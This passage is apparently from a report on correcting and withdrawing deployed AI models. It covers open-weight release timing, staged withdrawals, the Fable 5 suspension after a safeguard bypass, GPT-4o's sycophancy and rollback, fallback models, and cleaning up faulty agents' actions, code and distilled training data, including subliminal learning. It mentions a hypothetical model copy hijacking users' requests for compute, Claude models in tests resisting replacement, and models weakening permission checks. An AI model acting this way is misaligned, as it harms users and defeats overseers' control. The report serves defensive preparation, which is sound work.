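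Even a carefully run short preview misses faults that are rare or slow to appear. It can also miss what happens once people alter the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning to publish a model's weights could first let people fine-tune the hosted model on any data they choose. The developer would then see roughly what users will do with the weights while it can still stop them.

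Other intermediate steps are less practical at present. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and give users the rest, so that nobody can run the whole model without the developer. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and the constant traffic between the two parts makes the model slow. A developer can also tie a model to particular secure chips, but this requires specialised hardware. Or it can publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing software can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Mistral Large 4 is at least 10,000 times as large.

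### How much time withholding the weights buys

Keeping a model's weights private only delays the day when people can download a comparable model, because other companies will eventually publish one. The delay has become shorter. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as cited by Özcan and colleagues. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. By May 2026, Epoch estimated the gap at about four months.

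These are estimates of general ability, and the gap varies by field. Tom's Hardware reported that the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro tied with the closed Grok 4.7 at 56 points on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index. GPT-6 Astra scored 33, mostly because it declined some of the tasks. On one part of the index where Astra scored well, it reached 37% and MiMo reached 26%. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's refusals, an open model may already be the better choice.

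When one company withholds its weights, then, defenders against misuse gain roughly four months, and perhaps less in cybersecurity. They can use the time to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Whether they get even that much time depends on other developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes something similar after minimal evaluation. They want common standards under which developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

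A competitor's open model won't have exactly the same alignment mistakes as the developer's own, so a company that hosts its model can correct them for as long as it keeps the weights private, however many other models people can download. The four months that open models take to catch up are more useful as a guide to when to publish. By then, publishing adds little to what misusers can do, and the developer has had about 120 days to watch its model in use. Suppose a fault takes 40 days on average to discover, with the same chance of discovery each day. A 23-day preview, like Mistral's, would reveal it 44% of the time, compared with 95% for a hosted period of 120 days.

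A developer that waits that long loses much of what it hoped to gain from publishing. An open model attracts users by being better than other open models, so one that only matches them will attract fewer. Companies that publish in order to compete, as Mistral does, will therefore prefer short previews. A company that earns its money from hosted models and publishes mainly to help researchers loses less by waiting.

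The gap between hosted and published models also limits how much people can learn from a dangerous model while its developer can still switch it off. Suppose a company builds the first model capable enough that a serious misalignment could be disastrous, and keeps it hosted. If the gap stays at four months and no developer withholds its weights, another developer will publish a model of similar ability four months later, and nobody will be able to recall it. In that time, the first company could complete 24 consecutive rounds of correction if it needed five days to notice and undo each fault, or three if it needed 40 days. What it learned would protect users of the later model only if that model's developer had heard about it and applied it before publishing.

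## Withdrawing a hosted model and keeping an older one to return to

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model when it discovers a fault. It has to decide how much to withdraw, because ending all access over a fault in one feature also hurts people the fault would not have affected. It also needs something to offer users in the meantime, usually an older model.

### How much to withdraw

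O'Brien and colleagues propose five kinds of correction, ranging from blocking one customer to shutting the model down. Their framework is mainly about catastrophic risks, many of them from misuse, and some of the measures work less well against a fault in the model itself.

| Correction | Examples | Fits best when | Weakness against an alignment mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocking some accounts, or admitting only approved ones | A few people cause the harm | Everyone who keeps access still meets the fault |
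| Limiting frequency | Caps on requests, tool calls or numbers of users | Harm grows with volume | Slows the harm without stopping it |
| Limiting features | Shorter memory, frequent session resets, filters on output | The fault appears only in long sessions or in recognisable outputs | A filter has to recognise the fault |
| Limiting uses | Bans on high-stakes work, removal of tools | Mistakes are costly only in certain work | The developer has to know what customers use the model for |
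| Shutdown | Ending all access, cutting power, destroying the model | The cause is unknown, or milder measures have failed | Hurts everyone who relied on the model |

A narrow correction disrupts users less, but the developer has to understand the fault first. Suppose the refund company takes away the refund tool as soon as the accountant reports a suspicion. The losses stop, but staff must now decide 40,000 refunds a week, which at five minutes each is full-time work for about 83 people. Once the company knows that customers' persistence triggers the fault, it can restore the tool and send staff only the requests in which a customer has asked three times. If those make up 5% of the total, about four people can handle them. So a developer should usually restrict a model broadly at first and narrow the restriction as the cause becomes clear.

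In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people but left the rest of the service running. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay completely after 16 hours and that Meta did the same with Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither model had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical incidents in which shutdown is the right choice. In one, attackers use another company's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a hosted model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts off everyone.

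In the other incident, one running copy of a model secretly replaces other users' requests with its own to get more computing power. About 15% of replies, and later 30%, are unrelated to what the user asked. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory. Only a tenth of the bad replies reach a person, because the rest go to software, so even if every person who saw one complained, the limit would take effect only when about 30% of all replies were bad. The night team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The company also refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether those models have the same tendency.

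### What to prepare

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare these corrections before they release a model. Their advice comes down to six steps:

1. Work out which serious failures are plausible, and update the list as the model's abilities and uses change.
2. Agree on a fallback with customers whose work is safety-critical. It could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.
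3. Choose the signals that will trigger a correction, and decide which correction each signal calls for.
4. Write a response plan that names the people involved, including lawyers and communications staff, and train them to use it.
5. Decide who can order each correction, and who can do so when that person is unavailable.
6. Get the cloud companies and other partners that host the model to adopt the same procedures.

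A contract that promises 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so withdrawing a model for a day would breach it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts include exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

A developer can give many employees the authority to restrict a model, much as Toyota lets any worker on its production line pull a cord to stop work. This makes it less likely that a real emergency will continue because nobody senior is available, but it also produces more false alarms. A developer can tolerate more false alarms if the first response is mild and easy to reverse, such as a one-hour limit on tool use. Some failures happen too fast for any person to stop, so a developer has to let software impose the first restriction. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software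 cost the firm $440 million in under an hour.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, extend this thinking to governments and cloud companies. Their proposals follow the four phases of China's emergency law (prevention, monitoring, response and recovery). In the response phase, developers would suspend both internal and public access to a critically dangerous model. Cloud companies could also cut off the computers a runaway model needs to spread. Companies could vet outside experts in advance and call on them in an emergency. After an emergency, companies would investigate without blaming individuals and rehearse past incidents and near misses.

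Suspending internal access can be hard to do completely. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found a copy from the model's family still running days after it believed it had shut them all down. Zhang and colleagues give more attention to preventing emergencies than to handling them. Their proposals for responding are brief, and they don't discuss what a developer should offer users in place of the suspended model.

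### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a model from all its users within hours of a US government order. The government acted because of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards, and Anthropic had not found an alignment mistake. The case is good evidence of how quickly a developer can remove a hosted model, but not of whether a developer would notice a fault in a model's own behaviour.

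Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted partner version, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on Friday 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model.

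The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

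Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published a log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request, at 9:59 p.m., failed. Willison therefore lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, though other customers may have lost it earlier or later. Anthropic presumably spent part of that time reading the order and deciding how to comply, so the technical work may have been much quicker.

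When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, its engineers replaced the model behind a running service, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic instead refused requests for Fable 5. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, but the service did not switch the script to that model. A company whose software requested Fable 5 by name and had no fallback model would have had to change the software before it worked again.

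Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, saying that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The same article reports that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.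 Anthropic's technical account is detailed, but the company also had the most to lose.

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had become worse, with restrictions on basic biology questions and on coding. Because the safeguards had changed, a customer that had carefully tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again after it returned.

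### Building a finer control in advance

Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for users the order didn't cover if it had been able to tell who they were, but it couldn't build such a check in an evening. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned to some users sooner, likely in part because Anthropic knew each partner by name and the government could approve them as a list.

Checking every user's nationality would be expensive and intrusive, and it might not be enough, because many people use a model through another company's product. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that an export control can also apply when a company's internal tools or automated agents query the model for foreign staff. Blocking by location is much easier, because a network address usually reveals the country. OpenAI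 blocked users in Italy that way in 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT.

Alignment mistakes have nothing to do with nationality, so a developer worried about them would build other controls. The most useful would probably let it switch off a single tool, kind of task, customer or model version without affecting the rest. The refund company would want to disable refunds for a single shop and to know which model version each shop was using. It should also test the switches while nothing is wrong, because a control first used in an emergency may stop too much or nothing at all.

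No developer can prepare a control for every possible order or fault. To decide which controls to build, it can ask what it would have to do if it learned of a given problem tonight. If it would have to shut everything down, it is worth estimating the cost of a more selective control.

### Who can order a withdrawal

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the letter relied on the department's powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. The department took the new position that using a model over a network was an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud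 software was not. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order.

Anthropic could obey the government's order only by withdrawing the model from Americans, though the order did not explicitly require this. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to use a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its objection also matters for alignment, because a developer has to guess what to repair if an order doesn't explain the fault.

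The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk that an official evaluation has found to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

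Withdrawing a product usually means that nobody new can get it, while recalling it means taking it back from people who already have it. A provider can do both with a hosted model by ending access, but it can't recall published weights.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. On 11 September, after reports of what OpenAI's agents had done, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even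 recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission is not known to have used that power.

The two routes suit different faults. The US government acted within hours, but its legal grounds concerned foreign access, and it is hard to see how they would apply to a model that flatters its users. The EU route can cover some alignment mistakes, because the EU's code of practice lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the main risks. But an evaluation followed by a dialogue could take weeks or months, so this route would be most useful against harm that builds slowly. Under both routes, the authority usually depends on the developer or outside researchers to notice the fault first.

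A cloud company that hosts a model can also stop running it, and a customer can remove a model from its own systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026.

### Deprecation and the fallback model

A developer can return to an older model only if it still has one in working order. Deprecation, the announced retirement of a model, usually removes that option. Developers retire models because each one they offer takes up computers and staff time, so they have to decide how long a fallback is worth keeping.

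Storing a model's weights is far cheaper than keeping the model ready to use. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs $20 a month. Running one copy might take a machine with eight graphics processors. At $2 an hour for each processor, that machine costs about $11,700 a month, and a busy service would need hundreds of them.

A developer that has only the stored weights may need days or weeks to bring a model back. Engineers have to make it work with software and hardware that have changed since it was retired, connect it to the current filters, and test it against attacks discovered in the meantime. Most of this work is unnecessary if the model already handles some traffic. Opus 4.8 was already handling some in June 2026 because Anthropic was sending it the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

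The fallback also needs enough computers. If an old model handles 10% of a service's requests and the developer withdraws the new one, the old one must immediately handle ten times as many requests. Engineers can load it onto the machines the new model was using, but they should practise this beforehand. If there still aren't enough machines, the developer can limit how often ordinary users can send requests and give priority to hospitals or emergency services.

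Developers usually give customers notice before they retire a model that other companies' software calls directly. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for its publicly released models. OpenAI gave about three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 in 2025, and a year for an older variant of GPT-4. These periods give customers time to move to another model, but they may be too short for a slow fault in the replacement to show up. Suppose a fault in a new model takes 180 days on average to discover, with the same chance of discovery each day. If the developer retires the old model 60 days after releasing the new one, it has a 28% chance of finding the fault while the old model is still running. If it keeps the old model for a year, the chance is 87%.

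In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it couldn't keep offering them all because the cost and complexity of doing so grew roughly in proportion to the number of models. Its reasons for keeping the weights included the interests of users who value a particular model, research on older models, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety. In some tests, Claude models facing replacement had acted in misaligned ways to avoid it, and Anthropic hoped they would have less reason to do so if retirement no longer meant deletion. It went further with Claude Opus 3, letting paying subscribers keep using the model after its retirement in January 2026 and offering developers access on request.

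Stored weights let a developer bring back a model it retired too soon, and researchers can use them to find out when a fault first appeared. But they are a poor substitute for a fallback, because a developer cannot restore an old model in an afternoon unless it has kept the model ready. Storage can also conflict with safety, because someone could steal the weights. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying a model among the possible responses to a very dangerous one. A company could resolve most of this conflict by storing the weights of such models more securely than those of its other models.

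Returning to an older model may not be safe. It may share the newer model's fault, and attackers have had longer to study it. The developer can prepare in advance by running every new test on both models. When someone reports a fault in the new model, the developer will then know sooner whether going back would help. If both models have the fault, ordinary software or human staff may be the only good fallback.

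### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Users can also push a developer to bring back a model it has withdrawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built creative work around GPT-4o or preferred its warmer style, and some described it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and it returned that month.

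OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and had not declared it unsafe, so it could bring the model back with little apparent downside. But an April update to GPT-4o had flattered users. OpenAI rolled that update back, yet by its measurements the remaining version still flattered people much more than GPT-5 did. On one test, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model 0.052. Users who chose to keep GPT-4o kept this fault, and those who liked flattery most had the strongest reason to choose it.

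The developer of a restored model can still reduce the harm it does. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user seemed to be in acute distress, to a more careful model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This is one of the milder corrections available, and it works only if the system recognises a conversation as sensitive. It would probably miss a long, cheerful conversation about a bad business plan.

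On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though on a service of ChatGPT's size that is likely to be hundreds of thousands of people. The model had stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision.

If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because of a serious alignment mistake, the same protests would have pressured it to restore a model it knew to be harmful. A developer could resist that pressure more easily if it had told users from the start that models are temporary, explained the fault plainly and let them save their conversations. Some would still object, because people find it hard to see something they like about a model as a fault.

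A developer can keep an old model ready without letting everyone choose it. After a launch, the developer can leave a small random group of users on the old model, which helps detect faults that emerge slowly and keeps the fallback in working order. Some of those users would grow attached to the old model too, but there would be fewer of them, and they wouldn't be people who had chosen it for its faults.

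## Cleaning up what a withdrawn model has already produced

Rolling back the refund model would not undo its 3,600 improper payments or correct the false reasons recorded for them. An agent may also leave behind changed records in other companies' systems, notes it stored for later use, code, text that engineers used to train other models, and advice that people followed.

Most of what a withdrawn model has produced is minor. A clumsy email or a summary that somebody read once does no further harm. The developer should first look for output that people or software still use, such as a program that runs every night. Code, stored notes and training text also need early attention because they can pass a mistake on to the next model.

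### Actions in outside systems

Whether anyone can reverse an agent's action depends partly on what people prepared beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo, such as delivering a message to an outsider. Under its scheme, an action is exactly reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition but not the other two.

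They also rated 536 tools that agents can use, and put 62% in the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203 tools, 115 fell into the worst class. These are draft ratings. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest moved to a less reversible class.

A company that runs agents can prepare for recovery as follows:

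1. Save a snapshot of whatever the agent is about to change, and confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts.
2. Prefer reversible forms of the same change. The agent can archive a file instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft.
3. For each change in another company's system, write down a compensating action in advance, such as a cancellation for a booking.
4. Identify the steps that nobody could reverse or compensate, and require a person's approval for each.
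5. Log every action that takes effect outside, in a place the agent can't edit.

If the agent turns out to be faulty, engineers stop it and run the compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened an account and then placed an order from it, the engineers have to cancel the order before closing the account. *POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems that work this way. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent with a list of the actions taken. POLAR works out a recovery sequence for an action in advance, so a person can read it before approving the action. But it doesn't simulate everything the action would change, so the sequence could miss a side effect.

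Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the agent's starting copy, which erased both edits. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row added afterwards. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version, preserved later work in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. These were small tests on local files, with one change at a time, so they don't measure how often the problem arises in practice. The problem will probably be worse for faults that take a long time to notice. After six weeks, a snapshot of a busy file is of little use except for comparison.

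Engineers who restart an agent from a saved point also need the log of its outside actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a prototype called ACRFence that records irreversible effects and checks that record when an agent is restored, so that the agent doesn't repeat a payment it has already made.

Approving an agent's actions takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted how often the software would have stopped to ask. It would have asked 1,904 times in 8,761 actions, or about once every five actions. A crude rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have asked 1,895 times. In a separate set of recorded attacks, the detailed rules would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 cases they could analyse, compared with 18 for the crude rule. Nobody answered any of these requests. A person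 who has to approve every fifth action may soon stop reading the requests, so a company would do better to keep approvals for the few steps that could do serious, lasting harm.

### Stored memories and settings

Many agents keep information outside the model's weights, such as notes about customers, standing instructions and tool settings, and some agents rewrite these themselves. A withdrawn model's mistakes can therefore keep affecting decisions after a rollback. Suppose the refund model also kept notes, and recorded that a customer's last parcel arrived broken after he talked his way into a refund. After the rollback, the older model would read that note and treat his next claim as more credible.

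*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes treating each change an agent makes to itself as a small release. The developer freezes the proposed change, tests it on fresh data and checks it against fixed rules, such as limits on permissions. The developer then tries the change on a small share of the work, as in a staged rollout, and adopts it only if the trial goes well. To allow rollback, the developer keeps the earlier settings, the tool versions, and either a snapshot of the agent's memory or a tested way to convert the memory back. Lonkar also recommends that developers identify an agent's irreversible actions beforehand and control them more strictly.

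All of Lonkar's experimental results come from Monte Carlo simulations, which draw thousands of random cases from assumed probabilities, and no real agent took part. In each simulated campaign, an agent proposed ten changes, each equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and an automatic grader scored them. Each harmful change lowered true performance by 0.10. When the grader overrated every change by 0.25, a harmful change looked like an improvement of 0.15. In 2,997 of 3,000 such campaigns, a developer who trusted the grader accepted at least one harmful change. A developer who first measured the grader's error against a trusted procedure accepted none.

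With 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 for measuring the grader, the extra check rejected between 24% and 47% of the helpful changes, depending on the grader's error. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. The simulations support checking graders, but they don't test the recovery steps.

Stored notes are easy to correct if each one is labeled with its date and the version of the model that wrote it. The developer can set aside everything the faulty version wrote and let the older model rebuild what it needs from the original records. Without those labels, the developer has to choose between keeping false notes and deleting useful ones.

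### Code

Code can outlast the model that wrote it by years. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 changes that five AI coding assistants had made to 6,299 public software projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change, then looked for the same problems in the latest version. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. The share was similar for problems over nine months old (22.8%) and under three months old (21.3%), which suggests that developers tend to fix a problem early or leave it.

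About 89% of the problems involved style and upkeep, such as unused variables. The assistants fixed slightly more of these than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues did not track human-written code, so their results don't show whether AI-written faults last longer than human-written ones. Their checkers also look for known patterns, so they could miss the effects of a model's habit of weakening permission checks that get in its way.

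Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to its shared codebase, in May 2026. Suppose another company relied on AI as heavily and discovered that one of its models had been weakening permission checks. The remaining figures are assumptions. The company's codebase has 20 million lines, and it merges 2 million a month. The faulty model wrote a quarter of the AI-written lines, and a tenth of the lines it wrote affect permissions. A reviewer can check 300 lines an hour for 120 hours a month.

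| What the company's records show | Lines to re-check | Hours | Reviewers needed for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who wrote the code | 2,000,000 | 6,667 | 56 |
| Which lines AI wrote | 1,600,000 | 5,333 | 44 |
| Which model wrote each line | 400,000 | 1,333 | 11 |
| Which model, and which lines affect permissions | 40,000 | 133 | 1 |

Halving the review speed would double the hours and reviewers in every row. Noticing the fault after three months would triple them, along with the lines of code. Neither change would affect the ratios between rows. A label that only identifies code as AI-written saves a fifth of the work, because AI wrote most of the code. A label that also identifies the model saves much more.

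Provenance records, which show what produced a piece of work and when, have to be made when the model writes the code, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them by reading it later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising machine-written code without help. When the researchers told them that code was machine-written, they checked it more thoroughly and repaired it better. The record also has to be kept when the code is merged. If an editing program records the model's name but the shared codebase doesn't keep it, the company's history will look complete when it isn't. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its own system for attributing code.

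There are early attempts at standard records. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft from a company that makes AI coding software, sets out a common format for recording which model and conversation produced a piece of code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells contributors to the Linux operating system to name the AI tool and the model version in a tag. A patch in the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed in July to replace those details with "LLM". That would be simpler for contributors, but the tag could no longer be used to find a particular faulty model's code, which is the situation in the second row of the table.

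Automated reviewers could reduce the work, which would help companies like Anthropic that say their human reviewers are already a bottleneck. Anthropic estimates that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But an automated reviewer may have the same fault it is looking for, especially if it comes from the same family of models.

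A company that trains models should first re-check the code it uses to train, test and monitor them. A fault in a billing page will eventually produce complaints, but a weakened safety test could let faults in the next model go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues measured only ordinary defects, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Text that trains other models

Developers often train one model on text that another wrote. In distillation, a common way to build a cheaper model, they train a "student" to imitate a "teacher". If the teacher had a fault, removing every example that displays it may not protect the student. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could acquire a teacher's trait even after such filtering, and called this subliminal learning.

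van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the main experiment. Researchers give a teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't in the right format or that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and ask it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they train a second student on numbers from a model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment, and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

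The replication found the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes very strongly. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. For one animal, a statistical classifier could barely tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

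In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed on only if the teacher and student came from the same base model or from bases that behaved alike. This is probably because the weight changes that produce a trait also slightly alter which numbers the model chooses. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to make the same choices ends up with similar changes, while a student with different weights would change in other ways. A developer's own models may therefore be the most exposed, because developers often fine-tune several models from one base. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) cites evidence that natural language can pass traits even between different base models, although the filtered text in that study still contained ideas associated with the trait.

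A trait can also last for several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model that learned only from numbers generated by the model before it. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model never did in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

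*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general danger. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Subliminal learning was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student received. In one test, a student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with a normal rate of 8.9%. A developer that trains all of a model's weights may therefore face little risk from hidden signals in numbers.

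This dependence on instructions also makes the trait harder to find. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed traces of the preference. A developer that tested a student under only one set of instructions could wrongly conclude that it lacked the trait.

A model can pass on a fault through visible examples in its outputs, without any hidden signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unintentionally rewarded metaphors involving creatures such as goblins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the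 training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

OpenAI's account is weak evidence of how much the reused text mattered, because it doesn't separate the text's effect from the reward's. It does show that a fault may reach a successor model before the source of the fault is withdrawn. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but no single word identifies text that shows a tendency to flatter or to exceed instructions.

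Deleting the teacher doesn't correct the student, because training has already changed the student's own weights. Deletion only stops the teacher from producing more training text, unless its weights were published and other people have copies. The developer can correct the student by going back to a version saved before it was trained on the teacher's text and retraining that version on other data. Training the existing student against the fault takes less compute, but the developer has to know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's trait as well as the trait itself, so a test for the known fault may miss others.

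The developer also cannot rely on picking out the harmful examples afterwards. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that keeping only the examples with the least estimated influence sometimes reduced subliminal learning no more than keeping a random selection. A provenance record would let the developer remove everything the faulty teacher model wrote, whatever it contained, and identify the student models trained on it.

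### Advice people have acted on

A company that hosts a model may still have the conversation in which the model gave bad advice, but it usually has no record of what the person did next. For example, OpenAI could count GPT-4o's flattering replies from April 2025, but not the people who left a job because of one. The lasting harm from advice is therefore harder to estimate than the harm from code or payments.

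If the fault is specific, such as a wrong dose for a particular medicine, the developer can search its records and warn the people who received it. A warning that the model may have agreed with someone too readily gives that person much less to act on. Most bad advice is minor, and people ignore it or soon find out that it was wrong. The developer should first warn people about decisions that are hard to reverse, such as having medical treatment or signing a contract, while they may still have time to reconsider.

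## Keeping a model removable once others depend on it

A developer can stop serving a hosted model within hours, but customers who depend on it may need months to manage without it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after launch, before anyone could build much around it. The US Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In February 2026 its leaders ordered the department to stop using them, and 220 days later it reported that it had.

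### How dependence builds

Suppose a large retailer adopts the refund model, and its engineers adjust their prompts until the model files reasons in the format their accounting software expects. Another model would respond differently to the same prompts, so replacing the refund model means retesting every prompt and rewriting some of them.

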